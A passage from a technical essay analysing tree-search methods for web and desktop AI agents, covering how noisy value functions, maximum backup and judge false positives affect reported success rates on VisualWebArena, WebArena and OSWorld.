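Q(v) ← max(Q(v), V_new)

so every state keeps the best score found anywhere below it. The selection formula uses this maximum:

Q_max(v, a) + c √(total visits to all actions in v / (N(v, a) + 1))

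Agent Alpha's bonus uses neither a logarithm nor a probability from the agent model. For an action tried once in 20 visits, the bonus with c = 1 is about 3.16, compared with 1.73 in the standard formula, so the search returns to neglected actions sooner. However, Agent Alpha's scores range from −1 to 1, twice the standard range, which offsets much of the difference.

Suppose the phone-case search has made four visits by way of the query, with scores of 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, and one visit each to the category and the scrolled homepage. The 0.9 is the cart with the wrong case, and the two later scores come from pages the agent opened from there. Under the Agent Alpha formula with c = 0.5, the two kinds of backup lead to different choices:

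| Backup | Query branch | Category branch | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.00 | 0.40 + 0.87 = 1.27 | Category |
| Maximum | 0.90 + 0.55 = 1.45 | 0.40 + 0.87 = 1.27 | Query |

Tang and colleagues give two reasons for using the maximum. The first is that the agent needs only one path that works, and a mean penalises a good path for the bad ones beside it. This makes sense, and in their tests the maximum did much better than the mean. The second is that a mean takes too long to expose a wrong action, because earlier high scores keep it up. But this objection applies even more to the maximum, which later low scores can't reduce at all. In the example, the two scores of 0.2 lower the mean from 0.7 to 0.45 but leave the maximum at 0.9, so an overestimate stays in the tree for the rest of the search.

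### Who decides that the search is over

Tang and colleagues write that Agent Alpha stops when its budget runs out or the task succeeds. They don't explain who or what judges success, and the meaning of the 77% depends on that.

The prompts suggest that a model might decide whether the task is complete. One requires the agent to reread the instruction, look for visible proof and compare any file name letter by letter before it declares the task done. Another, used to review the path so far, includes an option to report that the task is complete. A score of 1.0 could also end the search. In each case, the result would depend on the system's own judgement of completion, as a test of self-evaluation requires.

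Alternatively, the system could run OSWorld's checker on states during the search. Suppose five branches each end in a state that the agent believes is finished, and each has an independent 30% chance of being correct. If the checker can test each state until one passes, the task succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If the system must submit one state and its scorer can't distinguish correct states from incorrect ones, the probability is 30%. Running the checker during the search means the value function only has to guide the search near a solution, not identify one.

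Code would settle the question, but Tang and colleagues did not link to any when they posted the paper in February 2026, and none seems to have been released since. The risk is smaller for R-MCTS. Yu and colleagues write that a run ends when the agent issues the stop action or reaches its step limit, and that the benchmark returns a reward only then. Their code is also public, in Agent-E3's *ExACT* repository, so others can check how the search ends. Until similar details are available for Agent Alpha, its headline result is evidence that the whole system works on OSWorld, but only weak evidence that its scorer can detect when a task is finished.

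### Scoring screens that a model predicts

Agent Alpha can try hundreds of actions because OSWorld runs in virtual machines. WebDreamer, which Gu and colleagues built for live sites, instead scores a model's description of what an action would do. The agent first proposes several candidate actions, as in Koh and colleagues' method, and the model discards those that aren't worth simulating. After the agent carries out the best action, it plans again from the real page. The run ends when the agent stops, reaches its step limit or repeats an action more than three times.

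Replanning limits how long a wrong prediction can mislead the agent, but it comes too late if the chosen action can't be undone. Suppose the model predicts that clicking "add to cart" will put a phone case in the cart, but the real shop requires the user to select a phone model first. The scorer rates the action highly based on the prediction. Even a scorer that is good at judging screens has no screenshot of the result to check the prediction against. If 80% of predictions are right and the scorer judges 85% of those correctly, both are right in only 68% of cases.

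Gu and colleagues came close to isolating the second model's errors by keeping GPT-4o as the scorer and changing the model that makes the predictions. WebDreamer completed 23.6% of the VisualWebArena tasks when GPT-4o made the predictions. It completed 17.2% with Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model whose poor predictions cancelled the whole benefit of planning ahead. An agent that doesn't plan ahead completed 17.6%.

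Training the small model recovered most of it. Gu and colleagues let a program click and type at random through web pages and had the larger Qwen2-VL-72B describe how each action changed the screen. They trained the small model on about 3.1 million of these descriptions, which raised the success rate to 21.9%. Because the small model learned to imitate Qwen2-VL-72B's descriptions, it may also have learned that model's mistakes.

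*WebOperator* also scores actions before carrying them out, but it doesn't write down what it predicts each action will do. A developer using WebDreamer can compare the written prediction with the real result to find out whether the prediction or the score was wrong. *WebOperator*'s scores still depend on a prediction, but it is implicit and can't be checked this way. *WebOperator* also uses best-first order. Dihan and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o and a budget of only ten steps, it completed more WebArena tasks than any earlier tree-search agent in their comparison, so strong results on these sites don't require Monte Carlo search.

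## What choosing the highest of many uncertain scores does

Best-first search, Agent Alpha and WebDreamer explore in different ways, but all three choose the agent's next step by taking the highest of many scores. A state can get a high score because it is good or because the model overrated it, so taking the maximum favours overrated states as well as good ones.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied people who compare options by their estimated values and take the highest. Suppose option i has the true value μᵢ and the estimate

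Vᵢ = μᵢ + eᵢ

where the error eᵢ averages zero. Each estimate is then right on average, but the winner's estimate is not, because an option is more likely to win when its error is positive. Smith and Winkler call the average gap between the winner's estimate and its true value the expected disappointment.

The gap is easiest to calculate when all the true values are equal and the errors are independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped). Errors alone then decide which option wins, so the expected disappointment is the expected maximum of n random errors:

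| Candidates | Winner's expected error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Koh and colleagues' search scores up to 20 states, and Agent Alpha can score up to 100. If 20 states all have a true value of 0.5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.69. The amount by which the highest score exceeds the true value keeps growing slowly as more states are scored.

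The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. When three options lie one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54 standard deviations (corrected from 0.22 in Smith and Winkler's original 2007 paper), and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. When they lie two standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.21 standard deviations, and the best option is chosen 92% of the time. Actions that an agent proposes from the same page are often close in value, so the smaller gaps are more relevant to a search.

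The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that choosing the highest score makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't make the choice a bad one. If all the scores are unbiased and equally noisy, the top one is still the best bet. This optimism does harm when the system uses the number itself, for example to decide whether a state has reached the threshold for stopping.

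A Bayesian correction pulls each score towards the average for states of its kind. With normal errors and normally distributed true values, it is

corrected score = m + k(V − m), with k = A / (A + B)

where m is the average true value, A is the variance of the true values and B is the variance of the errors. If m is 0.4 and the two variances are equal, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.65. The correction needs an estimate of how large the errors are, which requires states with known outcomes. It also leaves the order unchanged unless some scores are noisier than others.

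But the average error can't be assumed to be zero for finished runs. The checker's reward is 0 for a failed run and 1 for a successful one, so if a score between 0 and 1 is wrong, it is too high for a failure or too low for a success. These errors can make the search choose a failed state over a successful one. Suppose a search has reached one successful state, and each failed state has an independent 5% chance of outscoring it. The successful state wins against four failures with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%, and against 19 failures with probability 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. A wider search is also more likely to contain a successful state, so whether it helps depends on which effect is larger.

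### Errors that averaging removes

Koh and colleagues' average of 20 verdicts per state reduces the random part of the error, but not the part common to all the verdicts, such as a mistake caused by a page that the agent never opened. If the random part has standard deviation σ_r and the common part σ_c, an average of m verdicts has an error of

√(σ_c² + σ_r² / m)

If σ_r = 0.3 and σ_c = 0.1, the error has a standard deviation of 0.32 for one verdict and 0.12 for an average of 20. Among 20 equally good states, the winner is overrated by 0.59 on average when each state gets one verdict, and by 0.22 when each gets 20. Most of the remaining excess comes from the common error, so even an unlimited number of verdicts would leave the winner overrated by 0.19 on average.

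Averaging can also make the system more likely to accept a wrong answer. Suppose a cart contains the wrong phone case, and each verdict has a 70% chance of being "success". If the system took 20 independent verdicts and required more than half to be "success", it would accept the cart about 95% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a theoretical paper on dividing computation between producing answers and checking them, models this by giving each candidate its own chance of passing. Repeated calls on one candidate are therefore not independent evidence about whether it is correct.

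The effect of a shared error also depends on which states it affects. If the model overrates every state by 0.1, the ranking stays the same, although the search may stop too early. If it overrates only screens with a confirmation banner, those screens move up the ranking, and a search that reaches more of them has more chances to choose one. Extra verdicts don't correct this, but new information might, such as a screenshot of the next results page.

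### How false passes accumulate

A judge's verdict of pass or fail follows the same logic. Suppose the agent can't complete a task at all, and the judge wrongly passes 10% of its failed attempts. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false pass in n attempts is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

This gives 10% for one attempt, 41% for five and 88% for 20. The 10% is only illustrative, since measured rates vary widely between judges and benchmarks. But a judge that looks accurate on single runs can still be unreliable for deciding when to stop a long search.

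The formula can also exaggerate the danger. It assumes that the judge is equally likely to make a mistake on every attempt. Some tasks may instead produce convincing failures again and again while others never do. The table compares three judges with the same 10% average, all on tasks that the agent can't complete:

| Where the false passes occur | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
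| 10% of attempts on every task | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 20% of attempts on half the tasks, none on the rest | 10% | 34% | 49% |
| Every attempt on a tenth of the tasks, none on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, further attempts add no false passes, because the judge is already wrong on every task where it can be. A false-positive rate averaged over a benchmark can't distinguish these cases. To predict what a wide search would do, researchers need several attempts per task and the judge's verdict on each.

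### Easy and hard tasks together

A real task set includes some tasks that the agent usually completes and others that it almost never completes. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 on half the tasks and 0.02 on the other half. The judge passes 90% of successes and 20% of failures, and the system submits the first attempt that passes. All attempts and verdicts are independent.

On an easy task, one attempt produces a true pass with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and a false one with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. On a hard task, the figures are 0.018 and 0.196. As the number of attempts grows, the results for the whole set are:

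| Attempts allowed | Truly finished | Falsely finished | Nothing passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 14% | 58% |
| 2 | 39% | 23% | 38% |
| 5 | 46% | 38% | 15% |
| 20 | 48% | 52% | Under 1% |

Going from one attempt to five raises true finishes by 18 percentage points and false finishes by 25. Going from five to 20 raises true finishes by less than 2 points and false finishes by 13. Because true finishes rise at every step, a paper that reported only the success rate would show steady progress and omit the larger rise in false finishes.

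As the search continues, a larger share of the remaining tasks are hard, but the judge itself doesn't get worse. Most easy tasks pass on the first attempt, so 67% of the tasks still open after it are hard. After the fifth attempt, 97% are hard, and when one of these passes, it is usually a false pass.

If all tasks were equally hard, the share of passes that are false finishes wouldn't change with the number of attempts. If every attempt on every task succeeded with probability 0.31, the average of 0.6 and 0.02, one attempt would again give 28% true and 14% false finishes. Five attempts would give 62% and 31%, and the limit would be 67% and 33%, so false finishes would make up a third of passes in each case.

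Whether extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a false finish does. Going from one attempt to five is worthwhile only if a false finish does less than about 74% as much harm as a true finish does good. For going from five to 20, the threshold is about 12%. An agent that buys the wrong phone case and reports success may well do more harm than one that reports it couldn't find the right one.

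That comparison applies to a system that can report failure instead of submitting a result. Koh and colleagues' agent has no minimum score, so it always moves to its highest-scoring state. If a system always submits a result, nearly all the tasks in the last column also become failed submissions. The exceptions are correct attempts that the judge rejected. The total share of failed submissions in the example then drops from 69% with one attempt to 54% with five. Wider search still helps such a system, although more of its failures are results the judge accepted.

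Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They had models write solutions to short Python exercises until one passed the original unit tests. They then ran each accepted solution against a much larger set of tests to check more reliably whether it was correct. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Because the attempts are independent, this surprised them until they saw that most tasks were either very easy or very hard for a given model.

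They also built a model with two kinds of task. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, they put 58% of tasks in the easy group, with a success rate of 87% per attempt, and 42% in the hard group, with 13%. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through their formulas gives the chance of each kind of pass, provided that all earlier attempts failed the tests:

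| Attempt | Correct solution passes | Wrong solution passes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 15% | 21% |

If a wrong solution does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, even if further attempts are free. When Stroebl and colleagues used the models' actual solutions and set the harm at four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared.

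The false-positive rate climbed steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain why. Weaker models also produced more false positives than stronger ones, largely on a subset of tasks with poor tests. This concentration is more like the unequal rows in the table of false passes than a uniform rate.

### Why maximum backup favours crowded branches

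A tree search takes the maximum again at each level. In Agent Alpha, every state keeps the best score found anywhere below it, so a branch with many scored states has more chances of being overrated because one score was mistakenly high.

Suppose branch A has states with a true value of 0.4 and branch B has two states with a true value of 0.5. The errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Branch B's expected maximum is 0.5 + 0.56 × 0.1, or 0.556. Branch A's depends on how many states the search has scored there:

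| States scored in branch A | Expected mean of A | Expected maximum of A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.456 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.516 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.587 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.651 |

Once branch A has about 11 states, its expected maximum exceeds branch B's, even though every state in A is worse than those in B. The search then adds more states to A, which raises its expected maximum further. The exploration bonus counteracts this by sending the search back to B, whose expected maximum also rises as it gets new states. But the size of the bonus doesn't depend on how noisy the scores are.

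Gelman describes the same problem in ordinary decision trees, where an analyst picks the option with the higher estimate at each decision point and uses those estimates to value the whole tree. This value is too high on average because it takes the maximum of the estimates rather than of the true values. The maximum would be correct if the estimates were exact, since the agent can choose the best path.

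Averaging the whole branch avoids this bias but introduces another. If one of the 20 states in branch A were a finished task with a score of 1, the branch's mean would be only 0.43, still below B's 0.5. It may be better to score the branch's best state again with new verdicts and pass the new score up the tree. That would remove the random part of the winner's excess, because the new errors played no role in its selection, but the common part would remain.

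### Agent Alpha's regret bound

Tang and colleagues support their search with a theorem. It limits the regret, which is the total value that a search loses by selecting worse actions than the best one. After T selections, they state that

R_T ≤ Σ (8σ² ln T / Δ + (16 ln T) / 3 + 2Δ)

where the sum runs over all the inferior actions. Δ is the difference in value between the best action and the inferior one. σ² is the variance that remains in the scores after the agent's written reflections have helped to predict them. Tang and colleagues conclude that better reflections make the search faster.

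The proof defines an action's true value as the average score the judge gives it, and doesn't use the checker's result. If the judge gives an average of 0.9 to adding the wrong phone case to the cart and 0.6 to sorting by price, then adding the wrong case is by definition the best action, and sorting by price adds to the regret. Low regret would then mean that the search settles on the wrong case quickly. Likewise, σ² falls when the reflections predict the judge's scores well, including the scores that are wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often Agent Alpha completes a task.

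It doesn't quite describe Agent Alpha's search either. The proof is for a rule that compares average scores and adds a bonus that grows with the logarithm of T. Agent Alpha compares maximum scores, and its bonus grows with the square root of the total number of visits. Tang and colleagues acknowledge the first difference and say they chose the maximum for engineering stability. But the second difference changes how fast regret grows. Suppose two actions have fixed values of 0.9 and 0.4, and the constant c is 0.5. Under the printed formula, the search keeps giving about 22% of its visits to the worse action, however long it runs, so its regret grows in proportion to T, much faster than ln T.

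The bound is too loose to be useful at Agent Alpha's budget. For 20 selections among five actions, the middle term alone is 16 for each of the four inferior actions, or 64 in total, but 20 selections can't lose more than 20 points because the proof assumes scores between 0 and 1.

### What repeated sampling can achieve in theory

Other work does relate selection to true success. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* defines p as the probability that an attempt is correct, τ as the judge's true positive rate and f as its false positive rate. A system draws N attempts and submits one of those that pass, chosen at random. For a single task, its definitions give a success rate of

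(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), with a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p)

The first factor is the chance that a passing attempt is correct, which doesn't depend on the number of attempts, N. The second is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The success rate therefore can't exceed the first factor, however large N is.

The limit on success is low for hard tasks. With p = 0.02 and τ = 0.9, a false positive rate of 20% limits success to 8%. Halving the rate to 10% raises the limit only to 16%. For half of the attempts it passes to be correct, the judge can wrongly pass at most about 1.8% of failed attempts.

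*T1* (2025), a paper on checking small language models' answers with tools such as a code interpreter, contains a related proof. In a simplified setting where half of all answers are correct, a verifier that rejects more wrong answers always makes the best of N answers more likely to be right. For example, with five answers and a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the selected answer is correct about 80% of the time. Accepting every correct answer would raise this to about 82%, while instead accepting only 10% of wrong answers would raise it to 87.5%. Recognising failures matters more once a system has several attempts, because another attempt can make up for a rejected success.

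Small searches are safer than these ceilings suggest. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that, over N attempts, a judge's false positives reduce the success rate by at most N times the average false-positive rate, compared with a judge that accepts the same successes and no failures. With a false-positive rate of 1% and five attempts, the loss is at most 5 percentage points. At 20%, the bound for five attempts is 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

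These results cover verdicts of pass or fail, but most tree searches choose the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed that rule for language models that draw N complete answers and return the one with the highest estimated reward. Leaving out constants, and with rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the loss compared with a better policy is

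C × log(1/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

Here ε² is the average squared error of the estimated reward, measured over the model's ordinary answers. C measures coverage, or how likely the model is to produce the good answers. If the better policy produces only correct answers, in the same proportions as the model does, C equals 1/p, which is 50 for a task the model completes 2% of the time.

The first term falls as N grows, because the sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second rises, because the sample is also more likely to include a rare answer that the scorer badly overrates. Going from five attempts to 20 doubles the second term. Huang and colleagues also prove that on some problems the loss does grow at about this rate. Many searches may do better than this worst case, but it rules out any general guarantee that more attempts are safe.

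No selection method avoids this problem completely. Huang and colleagues prove that when coverage is poor enough, any method can lose at least a quarter of √(C × ε²) on some problem, whatever its budget. With C = 50 and ε = 0.1, that is about 18 percentage points.

A method called inference-time pessimism avoids the decline with large N. It sets a cutoff and chooses at random among the answers that score above it, with a probability proportional to how far each score exceeds the cutoff. A parameter β controls how cautious the choice is. Suppose five equally likely answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. With β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.53 and the top answer has a 73% chance of being chosen. With β = 0.3, the cutoff falls to 0.3 and the top answer's chance falls to 40%.

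The method limits how far it can raise the probability of any one answer above the model's own probability of producing it. Suppose a model produces a convincing failure once in 1,000 attempts. If that failure gets the top score, choosing the best of 1,000 attempts returns it 63% of the time. Under pessimism with β = 0.1, the probability can't exceed about 1.1%. This limit protects only against rare mistakes. If 30% of an agent's runs end with the same wrong phone case in the cart and the scorer rates it highly, the limit doesn't help much because the agent already makes that mistake often. The right β also depends on the scorer's error, which users usually don't know.

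*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) combines the two approaches. It relates the loss to the generator's coverage and the verifier's trade-off between accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. It also notes that most studies of best-of-N sampling assume an accurate verifier, so the theory of imperfect verifiers is still at an early stage.

### Where the assumptions fail on screens

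All of these proofs concern complete answers from independent attempts, but the branches of a tree search on a website share their early steps. If the agent sets the wrong filter on the first page and the search never revisits that choice, the 20 states below it amount to one chance to succeed, not 20. The formulas then overstate how much a wider search helps. They may also overstate the number of false passes, since the judge tends to wrongly pass either all of a group of similar branches or none of them.

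A tree search also uses the scores to choose which states to expand, so it collects more states from the parts of the site where the scores are too high. Huang and colleagues instead measure the scorer's error on answers that the model would have produced regardless of the scores. A low average error on ordinary runs is therefore weak evidence that the scorer will be accurate on the states a search reaches.

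Tree search scores partial paths, so it can drop the correct one before it is complete. Best-of-N sampling avoids this risk because it compares complete answers, so a correct answer stays in the comparison even if its first steps look bad. If the correct path in a tree search has a 90% chance of staying among the explored branches at each of five steps, it reaches the end only 59% of the time. Backtracking can recover some dropped paths, but only until the search budget runs out.

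The false positive rate also depends on what the screen leaves out. Stroebl and colleagues' unit tests run the whole program, and the researchers can add tests when they find a gap. But a judge looking at the phone-case cart has no evidence about the unopened results pages, so its error is specific to the task and will probably recur on every branch that ends there. The average false positive rate in the formulas is far too low for such a task, and the first branch to reach the cart may already be a false pass.

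## Experiments that vary the search and the scorer

Experiments on complete search systems show whether the finished tasks that a wider search adds outweigh its extra wrong choices.

### What search added to GPT-4o

In 2024, Koh and colleagues ran their best-first search with GPT-4o on every task in two benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Without search | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (910 tasks) | 18.9% | 26.4% | 7.5 points, about 68 tasks |
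| WebArena (812 tasks) | 15.0% | 19.2% | 4.2 points, about 34 tasks |

If the runs with and without search were independent samples, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance gap) would be about 2 points on each benchmark. The VisualWebArena gain is almost four times that size, and the WebArena gain is a little over twice that size. Search helped on every site, with gains ranging from 2.6 points on WebArena's forum to 9.0 points on VisualWebArena's shop.

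Both agents could take at most five actions per task. Raising the limit to 30 for the agent without search increased its VisualWebArena score only to 19.8%, so extra steps alone were not enough. In one shopping task, the agent had to add two types of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, it added the first, went back to the homepage and got lost. With search, it tried several other actions after adding the first and found the second by typing a new query.

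Success rose most on tasks that take a person four to nine actions, from 12.7% to 22.2%. On tasks of ten or more actions it rose from 10.2% to 14.9%, which seems surprising because the agent stops after five. Koh and colleagues note that the difficulty labels are approximate and that shorter solutions may exist. Some of these successes may also be luck, since Andrade and colleagues found that the checkers can pass an agent that was asked for the cheapest product and bought the first search result.

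Some of the gain may come from voting among proposals rather than from the scores. At each state, the search samples 20 proposals and keeps the most frequent ones, while the agent without search can act on a single bad sample. Testing an agent that takes the most frequent of 20 proposals, without scoring, would measure how much this voting contributes. The main results don't include that control, but experiments that change only the scorer avoid the problem because the voting stays the same.

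### Budget, depth and branching

Koh and colleagues ran these experiments on 200 VisualWebArena tasks. The sample was easier than the full benchmark (the agent succeeded on 24.5% of tasks without search), and search helped more on it. The results are therefore better for comparing settings than for estimating how much search helps on the full benchmark.

A budget of five states per search raised the success rate to 32.0%, and 20 states raised it to 37.0%. The first five states added 15 finished tasks, while the next 15 states added only ten.

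With the budget fixed at 20, the shape of the tree also mattered:

| Depth | Branching factor | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 24.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 26.0% |
| 1 | 5 | 32.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 31.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 35.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 35.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 37.0% |

A search that looks only one step ahead, trying five actions and keeping the one with the best result, gives 60% of the full gain. More of the benefit therefore seems to come from seeing what an action does before committing to it than from planning several steps ahead.

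Considering five actions per state instead of three added 12 finished tasks at depth one and seven at depth two. Increasing the depth from two to five added only four, which could easily be chance. This small gain is partly explained by the search's budget of 20 scored states. A tree with five branches and two levels already has 30 states below the root, so a greater depth only changes which 20 the search examines.

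### Changing only the scorer

The next experiment kept the agent and the search the same and replaced the value function:

| Value function | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, 1 verdict per state | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, 20 verdicts | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, 5 verdicts | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20 verdicts | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's checker | 43.5% |

Every search proposed actions with the same procedure, so voting on actions can't explain the 8.5-point difference between one verdict and twenty. With a single noisy verdict, search kept only about a third of its benefit. LLaVA, an open model with 34 billion parameters, was further limited because it could take only one screenshot at a time.

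Koh and colleagues attribute the gain from extra verdicts to less noise in the scores, but fewer premature stops may also contribute. If the threshold is 1.0, a single mistaken "success" ends a search that uses one verdict per state. Suppose each verdict on a cart with the wrong phone case has a 70% chance of being "success". The search would then stop there 70% of the time with one verdict, 17% with five, and less than 0.1% with twenty, because all the verdicts must be "success". The cart may still end up with the highest score, but the search can explore other states first.

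The gap between GPT-4o's 37.0% and the checker's 43.5% is 13 tasks, and each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Both searches attempted the same tasks, so the uncertainty in the gap depends on how often their results differed. If the results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 4.9 points, and a gap of 6.5 points would be unremarkable. If instead the checker-guided search completed 23 tasks that the other missed, and missed ten that the other completed, chance would produce such an imbalance about 4% of the time. With counts of 33 and 20, it would do so about 10% of the time. Calculating the actual probability would require the results for each task.

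Another scorer might exceed 43.5%, because the checker gives every unfinished state 0 and so guides the search poorly. Until the search happens to reach a finished state, every state in the queue is tied, and the search order depends on how the program breaks ties. If the budget runs out first, the checker's scores also give no basis for continuing from the sorted list rather than the homepage.

A scorer that recognised finished tasks as reliably as the checker, and also ranked unfinished states well, could therefore beat 43.5%, but a scorer that sees only screens may never be that reliable. The 13 tasks roughly measure how much GPT-4o's scores reduced the search's success. They reflect two effects together, because GPT-4o recognises finished tasks less reliably than the checker but guides the search better before a task is finished.

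### Models that score their own actions

Only some of these results test self-evaluation in the strict sense, where the same model acts and scores. Koh and colleagues tried several pairings on the full VisualWebArena benchmark:

| Acting model | Scoring model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | LLaVA | 7.6% | 13.5% |
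| Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | 9.1% | 16.2% |

In the two self-evaluating pairs, search added 7.5 and 5.3 points. GPT-4o-mini is weak at the tasks but still scored its own actions well enough to benefit. Llama 3 had the largest gain, 9.1 points, with GPT-4o as its scorer, compared with 5.9 points when LLaVA was the scorer. Koh and colleagues' headline figure for Llama 3, a 119.7% relative improvement, therefore includes help from a much stronger model.

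These pairings can't show whether a model scores its own work too highly. Testing that would require keeping the acting model fixed and replacing it as scorer with an equally capable model from another family. The closest comparison is the scorer swap on 200 tasks, where GPT-4o did better with its own scores than with LLaVA's. LLaVA was weaker and limited to one screenshot, so GPT-4o could easily have overrated its own work without this comparison revealing it.

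### Choosing among whole runs

A simpler use of the same scorer is to let the agent make several complete runs and submit the one with the highest score. When Koh and colleagues tried this on the 200 tasks, the success rate levelled off at about 30% after seven runs. Tree search with a budget of five states, which takes about as much computation as five whole runs, reached 32.0%.

That two-point advantage amounts to only four tasks. It grows to about 14 tasks when the tree search is allowed 20 states, but the search then uses more computation than seven whole runs. More runs would probably not have closed the gap, since the curve for whole runs had flattened.

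Success may have plateaued because the extra runs repeated the same mistakes, leaving even a perfect scorer nothing better to choose, or because GPT-4o ranked successful runs below failed ones. The share of tasks with at least one successful run would distinguish these explanations. If that share was 31% after seven runs, the scorer chose almost perfectly. If it was 45%, the scorer picked a failed run on about a third of the tasks that the agent had completed at least once.

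Koh and colleagues cite Chen, White and colleagues' *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning? It Depends on the Discriminator* (2024) to support their view that tree search needs a more accurate scorer than whole-run selection does. "Discriminator" here means the scorer. The results on the 200 tasks fit this view. Tree search with one verdict per state reached 28.5%, no better than choosing among whole runs with the 20-verdict scorer, and it did better only when its own scores improved.

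### Other searches on the same websites

Yu and colleagues compared several search methods, using GPT-4o as both agent and scorer in each. They reported the number of tokens (the units of text and image data that the model processes) as a multiple of what the agent used without search. The breadth-first method explores the tree level by level and uses the scores to choose the best action it has found.

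| Method | Tokens | Classified ads | Forum | Shop | GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1 | 28.6% | 13.8% | 23.2% | 11.3% |
| Breadth-first | 3.2–4.7 | 30.7% | 19.5% | 29.2% | 14.1% |
| Best-first | 3.0–5.4 | 33.8% | 21.9% | 30.3% | 13.8% |
| Monte Carlo | 5.7–9.5 | 37.6% | 23.8% | 29.4% | 19.9% |
| R-MCTS, averaged verdicts | 6.0–7.6 | 40.2% | 25.2% | 31.9% | 20.9% |
| R-MCTS, debate | 7.4–10.1 | 41.0% | 28.7% | 32.3% | 23.5% |

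GitLab is the code-hosting site from WebArena, and the other three sites make up VisualWebArena. Yu and colleagues write that Monte Carlo tree search consistently beat the other methods. On the shop, however, best-first search did slightly better with fewer tokens, and breadth-first search was within about one point of both. The order in which the search visits states seems to matter little on the shop and more on the classified ads and GitLab. Because the Monte Carlo searches also used more computation, we can't tell from the table how much of their advantage comes from the order.

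A review of 80 VisualWebArena tasks suggests the same. R-MCTS with debate outperformed best-first search on ten of them, and Yu and colleagues attributed six of those wins to lessons from earlier tasks and three to better exploration.

With the best-first row, Yu and colleagues also repeated Koh and colleagues' experiment. Their scores are higher, partly because they reworded 127 instructions. GPT-4o often named the right item from a list of search results, but the checker required it to open the item's own page, so they made that requirement explicit. Every method improved as a result, so better search doesn't account for all of the gains over Koh and colleagues' published scores.

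The forum is a cleaner comparison because none of its instructions changed. With search, Koh and colleagues measured a rise there from 17.1% to 20.5% (3.4 points), and Yu and colleagues measured a rise from 13.8% to 21.9% (8.1 points). Because the gains differ this much between experiments, differences of two or three points between methods on a single site deserve little weight.

On all of VisualWebArena, R-MCTS with debate completed 33.7% of tasks, against 21.9% without search. Success fell to 30.2% when lessons from earlier tasks were removed from the action prompt, but only to 32.9% when they were removed from the scoring prompt. Replacing debate with averaged verdicts gave 32.5%. Each change to the scorer lowered success by about one point, which could be chance. Debate may have helped on the hardest tasks, where success rose from 19.9% to 23.6%, but it slightly lowered success on the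 easiest ones. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model considered problems that didn't exist.

A larger budget helped here too. With 15 states per tree, R-MCTS beat the agent without search by a relative 66% on the classified-ads site, which implies a success rate of about 47%. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, it raised GPT-4o's success rate from 11.2% to 19.4%.

### Agent Alpha on desktop tasks

Agent Alpha's score of 77.29% on OSWorld is far higher, but it uses GPT-5.2, a much newer model. Tang and colleagues compare it with Agent S3, from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues. In Tang and colleagues' table, Agent S3 reaches 72.58% by choosing the best of ten whole runs. Agent S3 used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so the 4.7-point difference could come from the models as well as the search.

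A second comparison used GPT-5-mini for both systems and included two weakened versions of Agent Alpha:

| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Agent S3, best of three whole runs | 54.29% |
| Agent Alpha | 64.27% |
| Agent Alpha, scoring each action separately | 57.96% |
| Agent Alpha, mean backup | 45.42% |

With mean backup, tree search did worse than choosing among three whole runs. Tree search is therefore not an advantage in itself, and whether it helps can depend on how the system uses the scores.

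The 19-point gap between maximum and mean backup suggests that, with at most 20 iterations, the mean did more harm by hiding good states among poor neighbours than the maximum did by keeping overestimates. However, if OSWorld's checker could end the search, the maximum would look safer than it is, because an overrated state would only waste some of the budget and could not become the final answer.

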